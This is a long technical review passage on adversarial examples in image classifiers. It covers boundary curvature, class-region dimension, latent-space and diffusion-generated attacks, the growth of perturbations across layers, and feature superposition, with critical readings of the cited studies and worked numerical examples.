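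If the boundary were a single flat surface, the search would have found only one direction that crosses it. That direction would be the normal, and every direction at right angles to the normal runs parallel to the boundary. An image in a ten-class problem has a boundary with each of nine other classes, so if all nine were flat, an exact search would find at most nine directions. The optimiser is not exact, but the slow growth in distance over 50 directions is hard to explain unless the boundary bends. Ford and colleagues had found the boundary nearly straight in flat slices through pixel space. Each slice passed through the image, one error found by noise and one found by an attack, so it showed only two dimensions.

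Paiton and colleagues also measured the bending. At a point on a smooth boundary, the curvature in a given direction is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary there. A flat boundary has a curvature of 0. For a direction v of length 1 lying along the boundary, the curvature is, apart from its sign,

vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖₂

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score difference F, which measure how the gradient changes. If the curvature is 2, the boundary departs from its tangent plane by about 0.04 after a sideways move of 0.2. In 3,072 dimensions, each boundary point has 3,071 principal curvatures, one for each of 3,071 mutually perpendicular directions along the boundary. ReLU networks consist of flat pieces and have no useful second derivatives, so Paiton and colleagues replaced the ReLU units with a smooth alternative.

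At every point they examined, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. It was more curved near adversarial examples than at points between two real test images. Near adversarial examples, it was also more curved in the directions the search had found than in random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, most of all close to the images. The two networks had the same design, so the difference came from training. A much larger design, WideResNet-70-16, gave similar distances when trained in the ordinary way, and similar curvatures in a smaller test on ten images.

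Adversarial training also changed which classes lay nearby. For eight of the ten starting classes, the 50 crossings were spread more evenly across the wrong classes in the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in the ordinary ResNet-50. On the larger network, this held for only six of the ten.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets, and a later proposal was that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them. Paiton and colleagues tested both ideas by measuring the distance to the boundary along 100 random mixtures of the directions found for each image. If adversarial examples sat in isolated pockets, most mixtures would miss them. If sharp protrusions caused them, the distance would jump wherever a mixture pointed between two protrusions. In most cases, the distance instead grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions. For a few images, the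 boundary was much further away between the directions than along them.

The smoothness is partly due to selection, because Paiton and colleagues left out mixtures that met the boundary only outside the permitted range of pixel values. These could be more than half of the mixtures on the ordinary network, and their crossings tend to be farther from the image. Even so, isolated pockets are unlikely to produce so many successful mixtures. The results are compatible with the other half of the pocket idea, that random sampling almost never finds adversarial examples. Fifty directions are fewer than 2% of the 3,072 available, so a random change typically has only about 13% of its length within them.

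### How many dimensions does a class fill?

Salvatore and colleagues turned from the boundary to the regions it encloses. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images to which the network assigns that class with a confidence above a threshold, usually 0.9:

{ x in [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of pixel values, and p(c | x) is the network's confidence that image x belongs to class c. Each sample starts as random noise, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The image is then changed repeatedly to raise the confidence in the class, with its values clipped to the permitted range, until the confidence passes the threshold.

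They summarise the spread of the samples by the participation ratio. If the samples have variances λ₁, λ₂, … along their principal directions, which are at right angles to one another, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because nearly all the spread is in one direction.

For an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for each CIFAR-10 class. For real photographs of a class, it was about 10. On ImageNet, the ratio was more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50, and about 20 for real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that adversarial examples exist because each class region fills so much of pixel space that every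 image must lie close to it.

CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, gave similar results. It has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues used the set of images whose similarity to a caption was at least 0.6 out of a maximum of 1. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague caption, and random noise about 0.25. The participation ratio was above 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and a string of random letters gave a statistically indistinguishable value. All the samples looked like noise. An image can therefore be highly similar to a caption without showing anything a person would recognise, and the caption doesn't need to be meaningful.

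Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most built to resist attack. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower participation ratios. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and its samples were unrecognisable. The most robust networks averaged about 250, which is about 25 times the ratio for photographs. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy had ratios of 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some of its samples for these classes looked like the animals.

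### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues model a class region as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with d dimensions inside a space of D. Its centre is a random point in the cube of possible images. They ask how far another random point is from it, and derive an approximate answer:

average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²

R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The squared difference between two random values between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, and moving within the ellipsoid can't reduce it in these directions. The second term is the distance that remains in the ellipsoid's own directions if the point lies outside it.

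In their simulation, the radii varied evenly between 6 and 30. The average squared distance was about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions and about 50 for those with all 3,072. The formula matches the first result because, when d is small, the second term vanishes and the first is close to 3,072/6 = 512. At full dimension, the first term is 0, √(3,072/6) is 22.6 and R is 19.3, so the formula gives 3.3², or about 11 instead of 50. The error comes from treating the ellipsoid as a sphere, which ignores how far a point can stick out along the short axes. Calculating the nearest point on the ellipsoid directly gives about 51, close to the simulated value.

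For an ellipsoid with 250 dimensions, like the class regions of the most robust networks, the second term is 0 and the formula is reliable. The squared distance is (3,072 − 250)/6, or about 470, so the distance is about 21.7. At full dimension, the simulated distance is about 7.

The model reproduces the trend, but a distance of 7 is still much larger than a typical attack. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 attacks is an ℓ2 change of 1.74, and Paiton and colleagues found a decision boundary within 0.25 of almost every image on an ordinary network. Such attacks could not reach an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions and these radii. High dimension alone therefore doesn't bring a region close enough to explain adversarial examples, and the region's size and position also matter.

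### How much of the estimate comes from the sampler?

The participation ratio measures only how evenly a particular set of samples is spread, not the size or dimension of the region they come from. A tiny ball around one photograph has a ratio of 3,072, the same as a ball that fills most of the cube. Ten classes also cannot each fill nearly all of pixel space, because they have to share it. Every perceptual manifold that contains an image has the full 3,072 dimensions in the strict mathematical sense, because if the confidence is above 0.9 at one image, it stays above 0.9 for small enough changes in any direction.

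That spread depends on where the samples start. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so it is nearly full-dimensional before the network influences it. For N samples of such noise, the expected ratio is about ND/(N + D). This comes to 3,063 for a million samples, the largest set that Salvatore and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, and the ordinary network's samples had a ratio of about 3,060. They also had the flat frequency spectrum of white noise, and the squared distance from the starting point to the class region was close to zero. The sampler had barely moved the noise before it stopped, so the measured ratio mostly reflects the starting noise.

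When Salvatore and colleagues repeated the procedure from real photographs, the distances to the class region were slightly shorter than from noise. This is good evidence that the region is close to photographs as well as to noise, but it is evidence only about distance. If the sampler started from photographs and moved them as little as it moved the noise, the end points would have nearly the same spread as the photographs, with a ratio near 10 instead of 3,060.

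In an earlier paper, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) avoided the noisy start by beginning with a training image from a different class. They drew a random flat slice of pixel space through that image and searched the slice for an image that the network would confidently assign to the target class. Two flat subspaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, the dimension of the whole space, as a line and a plane do in three dimensions. If a slice of dimension d is just large enough to meet the class region reliably, the region's dimension is therefore about D − d. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, the estimated dimension was above 3,000 for every class, and the choice of starting images made no difference.

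This method's estimate of dimension also depends on how close the region is, because the calculation treats the region as it appears from the starting image, and a nearby region fills more of the view than a distant one of the same shape. Both methods support the claim that an ordinary network has high-confidence images of every class that are easy to reach from almost any starting point, but neither measures the share of pixel space that a class occupies.

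The comparison of the 18 networks needs similar care. The ratio is partly a measure of distance, because samples that move only a short way stay close to noise and keep the ratio high, while a longer path gives the network more influence on the result. Networks that resist attack have boundaries further away, so some correlation between robust accuracy and the ratio would follow from this alone. The sampling procedure and the confidence threshold could also affect the correlation. The more robust networks often needed extra noise or momentum in the sampler, so the procedure was not the same for all networks. The threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for the more robust networks, because their confidence in correctly classified photographs is usually only 60% to 70%.

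Fort and colleagues found the opposite trend, in which networks that coped better with corrupted images had higher-dimensional class regions. The two trends may both be real, since one concerns resistance to attack and the other resistance to corruption, and the estimates of dimension also differ. If so, low dimension isn't a sign of robustness in general. Adversarial training could also lower the ratio and raise robust accuracy without either causing the other. Nobody trained any of the 18 networks specifically to have low-dimensional class regions. Training a network that way and then attacking it would test whether the dimension itself affects robustness.

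## What happens when examples are generated by moving through latent space?

A pixel attack usually leaves the picture looking the same, so it is hard to tell from the picture what the classifier responded to. Researchers can instead move an image's point in a latent space and use a generator to turn the new point into a picture. A short move can bend a stroke or close a loop, changes that people can see.

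### From a digit to its features and back

Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation*, used the classifier's own features as the latent space. They generated images to train a defence, but the images also show what lies between classes.

Zhou and colleagues' main classifier was LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST digits. They used the output of LeNet's second-to-last fully connected layer, a list of 500 numbers, as the features z of an image x. Let φ be the part of the network that computes these features, so that z = φ(x), and let f_p be the rest, which turns features into a label. They trained a generator G to rebuild each training image from its features by minimizing the average difference between x and G(z).

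To find a direction from one class to another, they fitted a linear support vector machine (SVM) to the features of a few labelled test images, usually between 20 and 200. An SVM places a flat boundary so that the gap between two groups of points is as wide as possible. The normal of that boundary, d, points from one class towards the other. An "attention" layer also gave each feature a weight, β, for its importance. The moved features and the new picture are then

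z′ = z + εβd and x′ = G(z′)

where β multiplies d entry by entry. Here ε sets how far the features move and is not a limit on pixel changes.

The weights appear in the formula because the SVM takes βz as its input. If β stays fixed, raising feature j by one unit changes the SVM's score by β_j d_j, so the normal in the original feature space is βd. With d = (3, 4) and β = (0.8, 0.2), the features move along (2.4, 0.8). The first feature changes three times as much as the second, whereas moving along d would change the second more.

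### A 0 that becomes a 5

One path began at a clear 0 and led towards the 5s. As ε grew, LeNet's label for the decoded picture changed from 0 to 5, a change that Zhou and colleagues call "transition". They judged that the pictures at ε = 9 and ε = 11, near the boundary, were ambiguous even to people.

This path follows a direction that separates 0s from 5s, so it should eventually produce a real 5. A classifier that changes its label where people begin to hesitate has therefore made no obvious mistake. But PGD cut the same LeNet network's accuracy to 0.6%, because its boundary was far too close to the digits in other directions, even though it was in a sensible place along this path.

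Zhou and colleagues also report that nearly all of the decoded pictures fooled LeNet at ε = 20. That success rate is hard to interpret because many of the digits may really have changed class by then, so the new labels could be correct.

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether pictures near a network's decision boundary are generally ambiguous to people. They used a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step, and steered it towards digits to which a network gave two labels with equal probability, or on which two networks confidently disagreed. The diffusion model kept the results looking like handwriting, whereas boundary images made without one tend to be noisy. After exclusions, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 pictures.

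People disagreed on more than half of the pictures. For about 80% of the pictures, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. But each picture received only about six answers, so one differing answer was enough to make a picture count as ambiguous.

The network's uncertainty was a poor guide to people's uncertainty. For one VGG network, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.08. This may be partly because Wei and colleagues chose pictures near a decision boundary, which narrows the range of uncertainty. After they fine-tuned the network on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74. The pictures therefore contained information about how uncertain people would be, but the network had not learned to use it from ordinary training.

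### A path from 1 to 7 that meets a 3

Zhou and colleagues also moved a 1 towards the 7s and found that LeNet labelled some of the decoded pictures as 3s, which they call "polymorphism". This isn't necessarily a fault, because a third digit can have the highest logit partway along a straight path from 1 to 7. A single linear layer turns these 500 features into logits, so each logit changes at a constant rate along the path. Suppose that after a move of length t the logit for "1" is 10 − t, the logit for "7" is t − 10 and the logit for "3" stays at 4. The logits for "1" and "7" tie at t = 10, but "3" has the highest logit between t = 6 and t = 14. Fitting an SVM to 1s and 7s doesn't prevent this, because the fit doesn't use the other eight digits.

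LeNet may still mislabel some pictures on this path. It labelled the picture at ε = 10 as a 7 and the one at ε = 14 as a 3, while Zhou and colleagues thought that people would more likely see a 1 and a 7. This was their own reading of two pictures, not the result of a labelling experiment.

### Do the features and the picture disagree?

Passing a moved point's features z′ through the rest of the network gives one label, f_p(z′). Decoding the features into a picture and classifying it gives a second label, f(G(z′)). Zhou and colleagues argue that the two labels should match. When the labels differ, they regard the decoded picture as an effective adversarial example and conclude that the classifier has "blind spots".

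That conclusion does not follow from the mismatch alone. To classify a picture, the network first computes its features and then applies f_p, so

f(G(z′)) = f_p(φ(G(z′)))

The two labels can differ only if the decoded picture's features, φ(G(z′)), differ from z′. If the generator reproduced the features exactly, the labels would always match, even for a very fragile classifier. The mismatch therefore measures an error in converting features to a picture and back.

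Some of that error comes from the generator. Its mean squared error on test digits was 0.00765, or a typical error of 0.087 per pixel (22 brightness levels). This is larger than the deliberate changes of about 0.06 per pixel that Szegedy and colleagues used to make a small digit network misclassify every image. The generator's errors are not aimed at the boundary, so they should rarely change the label of a clear digit, but a small error can change the label of a digit near the boundary. Sometimes no generator could avoid the error, because no image has the requested features. Features from ReLU units, for instance, are never negative, but adding εβd can make them negative.

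A fragile classifier can also contribute to the mismatch by turning a small difference between pictures into a large difference between features. The mismatch can therefore come from the generator, the classifier or both. One way to separate these causes is to decode features that have not moved and count how often LeNet's label changes, which shows the generator's effect by itself. Another is to ask people what the pictures show. Even when the two labels match, the classifier may be wrong, since both labels could be "5" for a picture that everyone reads as a 0.

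The path also depends on the SVM, which estimates the direction d from a small sample of digits. Only one linear layer follows these features, so LeNet's own boundary between 0s and 5s is flat in this space, and its normal is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. In 500 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 200 points under almost any labelling, so a perfect fit is no evidence that d matches LeNet's normal. A different sample would give a somewhat different path, perhaps one without any 3s. Fitting a boundary makes more sense for the house-number photographs that Zhou and colleagues also used, because they took those features from an earlier layer, where the network's boundary may be curved.

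### How well did the defence work?

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LeNet on a mixture of original and decoded digits, a method they named Latent Adversarial Defence. They then tested the network on digits altered by four pixel attacks. Two of these, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD), had a perturbation limit of 0.3. The saliency-map attack changes the pixels that most affect the label, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label.

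| Attack | Accuracy of original LeNet | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1.77% | 21.67% |
| Saliency-map attack | 8.71% | 39.89% |
| PGD | 0.6% | 9.44% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.14% | 98.48% |

Adversarial training on pixel attacks works far better. Song and colleagues cite an MNIST network trained this way, against which the best published attack succeeded only 10.4% of the time.

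Even the modest gains in the table are probably too high. Zhou and colleagues made the altered digits once, using the original LeNet, and tested both networks on them. The last column therefore measures how well the attacks transfer. An attacker who used the fine-tuned network's own gradients would probably push its accuracy below 9.44%.

The Carlini–Wagner result is not evidence that the defence works. The original LeNet classified 99.13% of unaltered digits correctly, so the attack lowered the undefended network's accuracy by only one percentage point. A similar search by Szegedy and colleagues had succeeded on every image they tried, which suggests that the Carlini–Wagner attack was set up incorrectly here.

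The training pictures also came from the test set. At each value of ε, Zhou and colleagues made 4,500 pictures from 500 test digits, then measured accuracy on the whole test set, including those 500. After fine-tuning with ε = 0.1, which barely moves the features, accuracy rose from 99.13% to 99.34%, a gain of 21 digits. The overlap cannot directly explain the whole gain, because the original LeNet would have misclassified only about four of the 500.

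The result on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, is more suspicious. Accuracy at telling whether a person was smiling rose from 91.40% to 99.85% on 2,000 test photographs, while accuracy under PGD fell slightly, from 12.25% to 11.75%. The training pictures seem to have come from the same test photographs, and a network that had memorised them would produce this pattern.

Another weakness is that each decoded picture kept its source image's label, so a 0 that had turned into a 5 entered the training data as a "0". Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary digits fell as ε grew, and attributed this to ambiguous pictures. *LADDER* (Zhou, 2022) later extended the approach to CIFAR-10, aiming for a better balance between ordinary and robust accuracy.

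### Keeping the class fixed

A year before, Song and colleagues had taken a different route through latent space, searching a generator's codes while holding the class fixed, at "3" for example. The search minimised a sum of three terms:

- The first falls as the attacked classifier becomes more confident in the chosen wrong class.
- The second keeps the code close to a random starting point, so that different searches produce different pictures.
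- The third falls as a separate classifier, trained together with the generator, becomes more confident in the intended class.

Unlike the path from 0 to 5, which was meant to change the class, this search tries to preserve it, so its successes are better evidence of mistakes by the classifier. Song and colleagues tested it on adversarially trained networks and counted a success only if the human vote confirmed the intended class.

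| Task | Success of the code search | Success of small pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 85.2% | 10.4% |
| House numbers | 84.2% | 59.9% |
| Faces (female or male) | 91.1% | 20.5% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the code search had to reach a particular wrong class but could make changes of any size. Still, training against small pixel changes gave these networks little protection against unusual-looking members of a class.

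Song and colleagues explain this by applying the linear argument to the code z instead of the pixels, which gives a score of roughly w_g · z + b. The size of the weights w_g depends on the generator as well as the classifier, because w_g combines how strongly the code affects the picture with how strongly the picture affects the score.

Most of the errors were specific to the attacked network. Song and colleagues tested five other networks on the MNIST pictures that had fooled it and that people had accepted. These networks classified between 77.1% and 95.1% of the pictures correctly. The highest figure came from a network with the same design but ordinary training, so a change of training was enough to remove most of the errors.

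### How many generated errors are real?

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of search with several generators in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. A genetic algorithm started from a picture that the classifier labelled correctly. It repeatedly altered and recombined latent codes, kept those that brought the classifier closest to an error, and stopped at the first misclassified picture. Two people then judged each picture, and 364 people took part in total.

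The table gives results for the larger of two search steps. It compares diffusion models with generative adversarial networks (GANs), the type of generator that Song and colleagues used. "Class kept" is the number of misclassified pictures that people recognised as valid and still assigned to the original class.

| Task | Diffusion: misclassified | Diffusion: class kept | GAN: misclassified | GAN: class kept |
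|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 | 12 | 96 | 42 |
| House numbers | 95 | 4 | 83 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 37 | 69 | 5 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 87 | 46 | 85 | 23 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 73 | 63 | 99 | 44 |

The diffusion search changed the classifier's label for every starting picture in all five tasks, but the share of confirmed errors ranged from 4% to 86%. In the other cases, the picture had changed class, it no longer showed anything valid, or the two judges disagreed about it. The low shares are expected because a search that stops as soon as the label changes tends to stop near the decision boundary, where a picture may be ambiguous.

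On MNIST, people confirmed 44% of the errors that Maryam and colleagues found with the GAN, compared with 85% in Song and colleagues' test. Much of the difference may be because Maryam and colleagues' search had no second classifier to keep the image in its intended class. The studies also used different classifiers and voting rules.

People may also notice that something is wrong with a picture while still recognising its class. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) asked 346 people to rate photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The altered photographs came from six attacks on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet. Three attacks changed colours and three used diffusion models.

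| Diffusion attack | Success against the network | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |

People noticed the changes made by all six attacks. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success doesn't correlate with how well it escapes notice. But in their averages, the more successful attacks tended to produce more obviously altered pictures (rank correlation 0.83). This suggests a trade-off, though six attacks are too few to establish a rule. The attacks may also have needed larger changes because the network was more robust than an ordinary one.

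### Pictures with features of two classes

Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, used a diffusion model to study a different kind of failure, in which ordinary photographs fool many classifiers without any attack. A common explanation is that the classifiers rely on context. For example, a ResNet-50 labelled a real photograph of a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplough, and the snowbanks and the bus affected the score for "snowplough" most. Collins and colleagues tried to produce such errors by steering pictures of one class towards another.

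The obvious method, adding the classifier's gradient to each step of the diffusion process, mostly failed to do this. The resulting pictures differed from those generated without the gradient only by a small pixel perturbation. Moving through latent space can therefore produce the same kind of adversarial example as an ordinary pixel attack.

Collins and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the classifier's logits over transformed copies of the picture before taking the gradient, because fine pixel patterns tend not to survive such transformations. They also changed the text guidance. A diffusion model can estimate a direction v_true towards pictures that fit a prompt such as "burger", and a direction v_both for a prompt such as "banana and burger". At each step, they combined the two:

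(1 − μ)ω v_true + μρ v_both

Here ω and ρ set the strength of the guidance, and μ sets how much it steers towards both classes at once. μ was set to 0.2 because larger values sometimes made the second object itself appear in the image.

The table shows how often ResNet-50, which supplied the gradients, and eight other ImageNet classifiers got the pictures wrong. The wrong class was either chosen at random or the one whose name was closest in meaning to the true class.

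| Pictures | Errors by ResNet-50 | Errors by the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, no attack | 5.3% | 2.9–10.9% |
| PGD | 99.4% | 4.4–11.8% |
| Classifier gradient only, random class | 99.6% | 25.8–35.0% |
| Classifier gradient only, similar class | 99.9% | 29.7–44.3% |
| NatADiff, random class | 96.9% | 36.8–60.1% |
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3% | 45.3–72.1% |

NatADiff's errors transferred far better than PGD's, but part of the difference probably comes from the generator. The pictures made with only the classifier gradient hardly differed from unattacked ones, yet the other classifiers misclassified about a third of them. With random target classes, the error rate stayed between 26% and 40% regardless of which of three networks supplied the gradient. This suggests that classifiers often fail on this generator's pictures without any attack. Compared with the gradient-only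 pictures, NatADiff raised the other classifiers' error rates by 11 to 25 percentage points for random classes and 16 to 28 points for similar ones. These increases are still large and fit the idea that different networks learn to rely on the same misleading cues.

The errors also depended less on exact pixel values. When ResNet-50 averaged its predictions over cropped, rotated and grey copies of each picture, PGD's success rate fell from 99.4% to 14.5%, while NatADiff's fell only from 99.3% to 96.6% for similar classes. AutoAttack, a stronger set of pixel attacks, still succeeded 79.4% of the time, so this test does not cleanly separate the two kinds of error.

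To check the labels, Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 pictures each, from 148 easily recognised classes. People chose the true class 91% of the time, the wrong class 7% of the time and neither 2% of the time. These classes leave out many of the hardest cases, such as similar breeds of dog, where the attack can succeed with a very slight change. People also could not answer "both". If a picture contains a burger and something much like a banana, "banana" differs from the recorded label but is not clearly wrong. Some of the errors may therefore reflect the rule that every picture has exactly one correct class.

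## How does a small pixel change become a large change in the network's features?

The latent-space attacks changed an image's features directly and decoded them into a new picture. In a pixel attack, the attacker instead changes the picture slightly, and the network's layers turn that change into a shift in the features. The shift can be large enough to make the features resemble those of a completely different image.

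### Copying another image's features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took two photographs, a source and a guide. They then looked for a small change to the source that would give it the guide's features at a chosen layer. If φ_k(I) is the list of activations that image I produces at layer k, the search minimises

‖φ_k(I) − φ_k(I_guide)‖₂²

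while keeping every colour value within δ of the source. They usually set δ to ten brightness levels. In one example, the source was a car and the guide was a dog. The altered picture still looked like the car, but its activations almost matched the dog's.

Most of the tests used CaffeNet, an early photograph classifier, and its layer FC7, which has 4,096 activations and comes just before the logits. The search did not use class labels, but on 100 random pairs, CaffeNet still gave the altered image the guide's class 95 times and never gave it the source's class. At FC7, the altered image was on average 12% as far from the guide as the source was. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) later let the attacker choose any list of activations as the target.

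The linear explanation doesn't account for this well. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image and repeated the search, the resulting images were still at least 80% as far from the guide image as the source was. An attacker therefore has to follow the gradient as it changes.

The search also worked on an untrained CaffeNet, bringing the distance down to 12% with one kind of random weights and 26% with another. This may be partly because CaffeNet takes in 154,587 pixel values, which gives the attacker about 38 to adjust for each of the 4,096 activations. But the number of activations did not reliably predict how well the search worked at other layers. The search often failed on small images, such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, unless the changes were large enough to leave visible traces of the guide. Ordinary attacks succeed easily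 on CIFAR-10, so copying a whole set of features must be much harder than changing a label.

### Growth from layer to layer

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and then applies ReLU units. The ReLU step can't increase the distance between two inputs, so the layer stretches a change by at most the largest singular value of W, written σ_max(W):

‖change after the layer‖₂ ≤ σ_max(W) × ‖change before the layer‖₂

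Ten layers that each stretch a change by a factor of 1.5 could make it 58 times as long. A change reaches this limit only if it leaves each layer pointing in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Random noise almost never does this, but an attacker can look for such a direction using the Jacobian, which lists how fast each feature changes with each pixel value. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) explains that, for very small changes, the Jacobian's leading singular vector is the pixel change that moves the features furthest. For larger changes, the best direction may be different.

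The length of the change in the features can mislead on its own, because a layer that multiplies everything by ten makes both the features and the change in them ten times longer. A better measure is the relative change, ‖δ‖/‖h‖, where h is the list of original activations and δ is the shift in them. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses both this ratio and the bound above to study network traffic classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the longest pixel change within the usual budget has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about 6% of the length of an image with typical pixel values of 0.5. If the shift at the last layer is as long as the features, the relative change has grown 16-fold.

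Sabour and colleagues also measured growth in a way that doesn't depend on scale, by comparing the units active for the source image with those active for the altered image. The table gives the number of units active for both images as a share of those active for at least one.

| CaffeNet layer | Attack on the label | Imitation of a guide |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 94% | 78% |
| Third convolution | 85% | 60% |
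| Fifth convolution | 70% | 33% |
| FC7 | 39% | 12% |

An ordinary attack left nearly all the same units active in the first layer, but fewer than half in layer FC7. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the features of most attacked images had moved close to those of the target class. In a ResNet-50, *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) found strong activations in irrelevant parts of the attacked image.

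In a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, the effect of a PGD attack grew layer by layer, while the effect of Gaussian noise peaked at the third layer, according to *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019). The paper attributes the growth of the attack's effect to the ReLU layers. This is compatible with the bound above if the growth is measured relative to the size of the features, since a ReLU layer can shrink the features more than it shrinks the change.

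In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison, using four convolutional networks on each of three datasets. They compared each image with attacked copies and with harmless copies that they had cropped, flipped or made noisy. For each pair, they measured the mean squared change in the activations at every stage and how many times larger it became at the next stage. They set a limit for each step at three standard deviations above the average growth for harmless pairs. At least one step exceeded its limit in 87.5% of attacked pairs and 3.6% of harmless ones.

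Part of this gap probably comes from the comparison itself. A crop or a flip alters the pixels far more than an attack does, but features can differ only so much, so the network can't amplify those changes as much. Random noise is a fairer comparison, but the limits combine all three harmless changes (crops, flips and noise).

Yun and colleagues also found that the largest step accounted for 70% of the total growth on average, and they concluded that the growth is concentrated in a few places. But they added the growth factors, even though successive steps multiply the change. If four steps multiply it by 10, 2, 2 and 2, the first makes up 62.5% of the sum, yet the other three still enlarge the change eightfold. The location of the largest step also varied. It was usually the last step, into the logits, on CIFAR-10, a late convolutional stage on CIFAR-100, and either a late stage or the first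 on ImageNet. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) had already reported a jump after the last layer of VGG-19.

Vision transformers also amplify early errors more than late ones. *Later Is Better* (2026) measured this for errors caused by discarding or merging parts of an image to save computation. An early error passes through more layers, and each can enlarge it. A pixel attack enters before the first layer, so it passes through all of them.

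### Features that share directions

These measurements show that the change grows, but not why a seemingly meaningless pattern of pixels pushes the features towards a particular class. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property, such as "has wheels", that the network represents as a direction in latent space.

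Suppose feature i has direction v_i, of length 1, and is active with strength a_i. The layer's activations are then h = Σ a_i v_i. A later layer can read the strength of feature j by projecting h onto v_j:

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over i ≠ j

The first term is the correct value, and the sum is interference from the other features. If all the directions are at right angles, every v_j · v_i is 0 and there is no interference. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d such directions, so if a layer stores more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 activations.

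Networks can tolerate the overlap because most features are absent from any one picture, so the total interference is usually small. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that a network can learn a threshold that removes weak interference. An attacker can get past the threshold by activating many features at once, just as small, aligned changes to many pixels add up in pixel space. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1. Raising each by 0.05 adds only 0.005 per feature to the target, but 0.5 in total.

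### The best attack on a compressed layer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best attack for a simple linear network. The network first compresses an input x into a shorter list h = W_e x, called a bottleneck. It then computes the logit of each class c as z_c = w_c · h, where w_c is the class's direction in the bottleneck. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the gap between the logits of a target class k and the original class j changes by

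(w_k − w_j) · W_e δ = δ · W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

As with a linear classifier in pixel space, the best change of a given ℓ2 length is parallel to the second vector:

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The vector w_k − w_j is the boundary normal in the bottleneck, and W_eᵀ converts it into a pattern of input changes.

Consider five classes, each with one input value that counts as evidence for it. The network compresses the five values into two dimensions and spaces the class directions evenly round a circle, 72° apart. It also uses the same direction to store and to read each class. To move an input from class 0 to class 1, the best changes to the five values are proportional to

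(−0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0, −1.12)

The attack therefore changes the evidence for classes 2 and 4 more than the evidence for classes 0 and 1. The normal to the boundary between classes 0 and 1 points at 126° on the circle. Class 2 lies at 144°, which is 18° away, while class 1 is 54° away. Someone who expected an attack on classes 0 and 1 to involve only those classes would find the pattern meaningless.

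Suppose the input is (0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.1), so class 0 has the most evidence. A change with an ℓ2 length of 0.037 brings the input to about (0.586, 0.514, 0.122, 0, 0.078), where the logits of classes 0 and 1 tie. Any further change in the same direction makes the network wrongly output class 1, although class 0 still has more evidence. Without superposition, the five directions would be at right angles. Reaching the boundary would then take a change of length 0.071, nearly twice as long, and the evidence for the two classes would be equal there.

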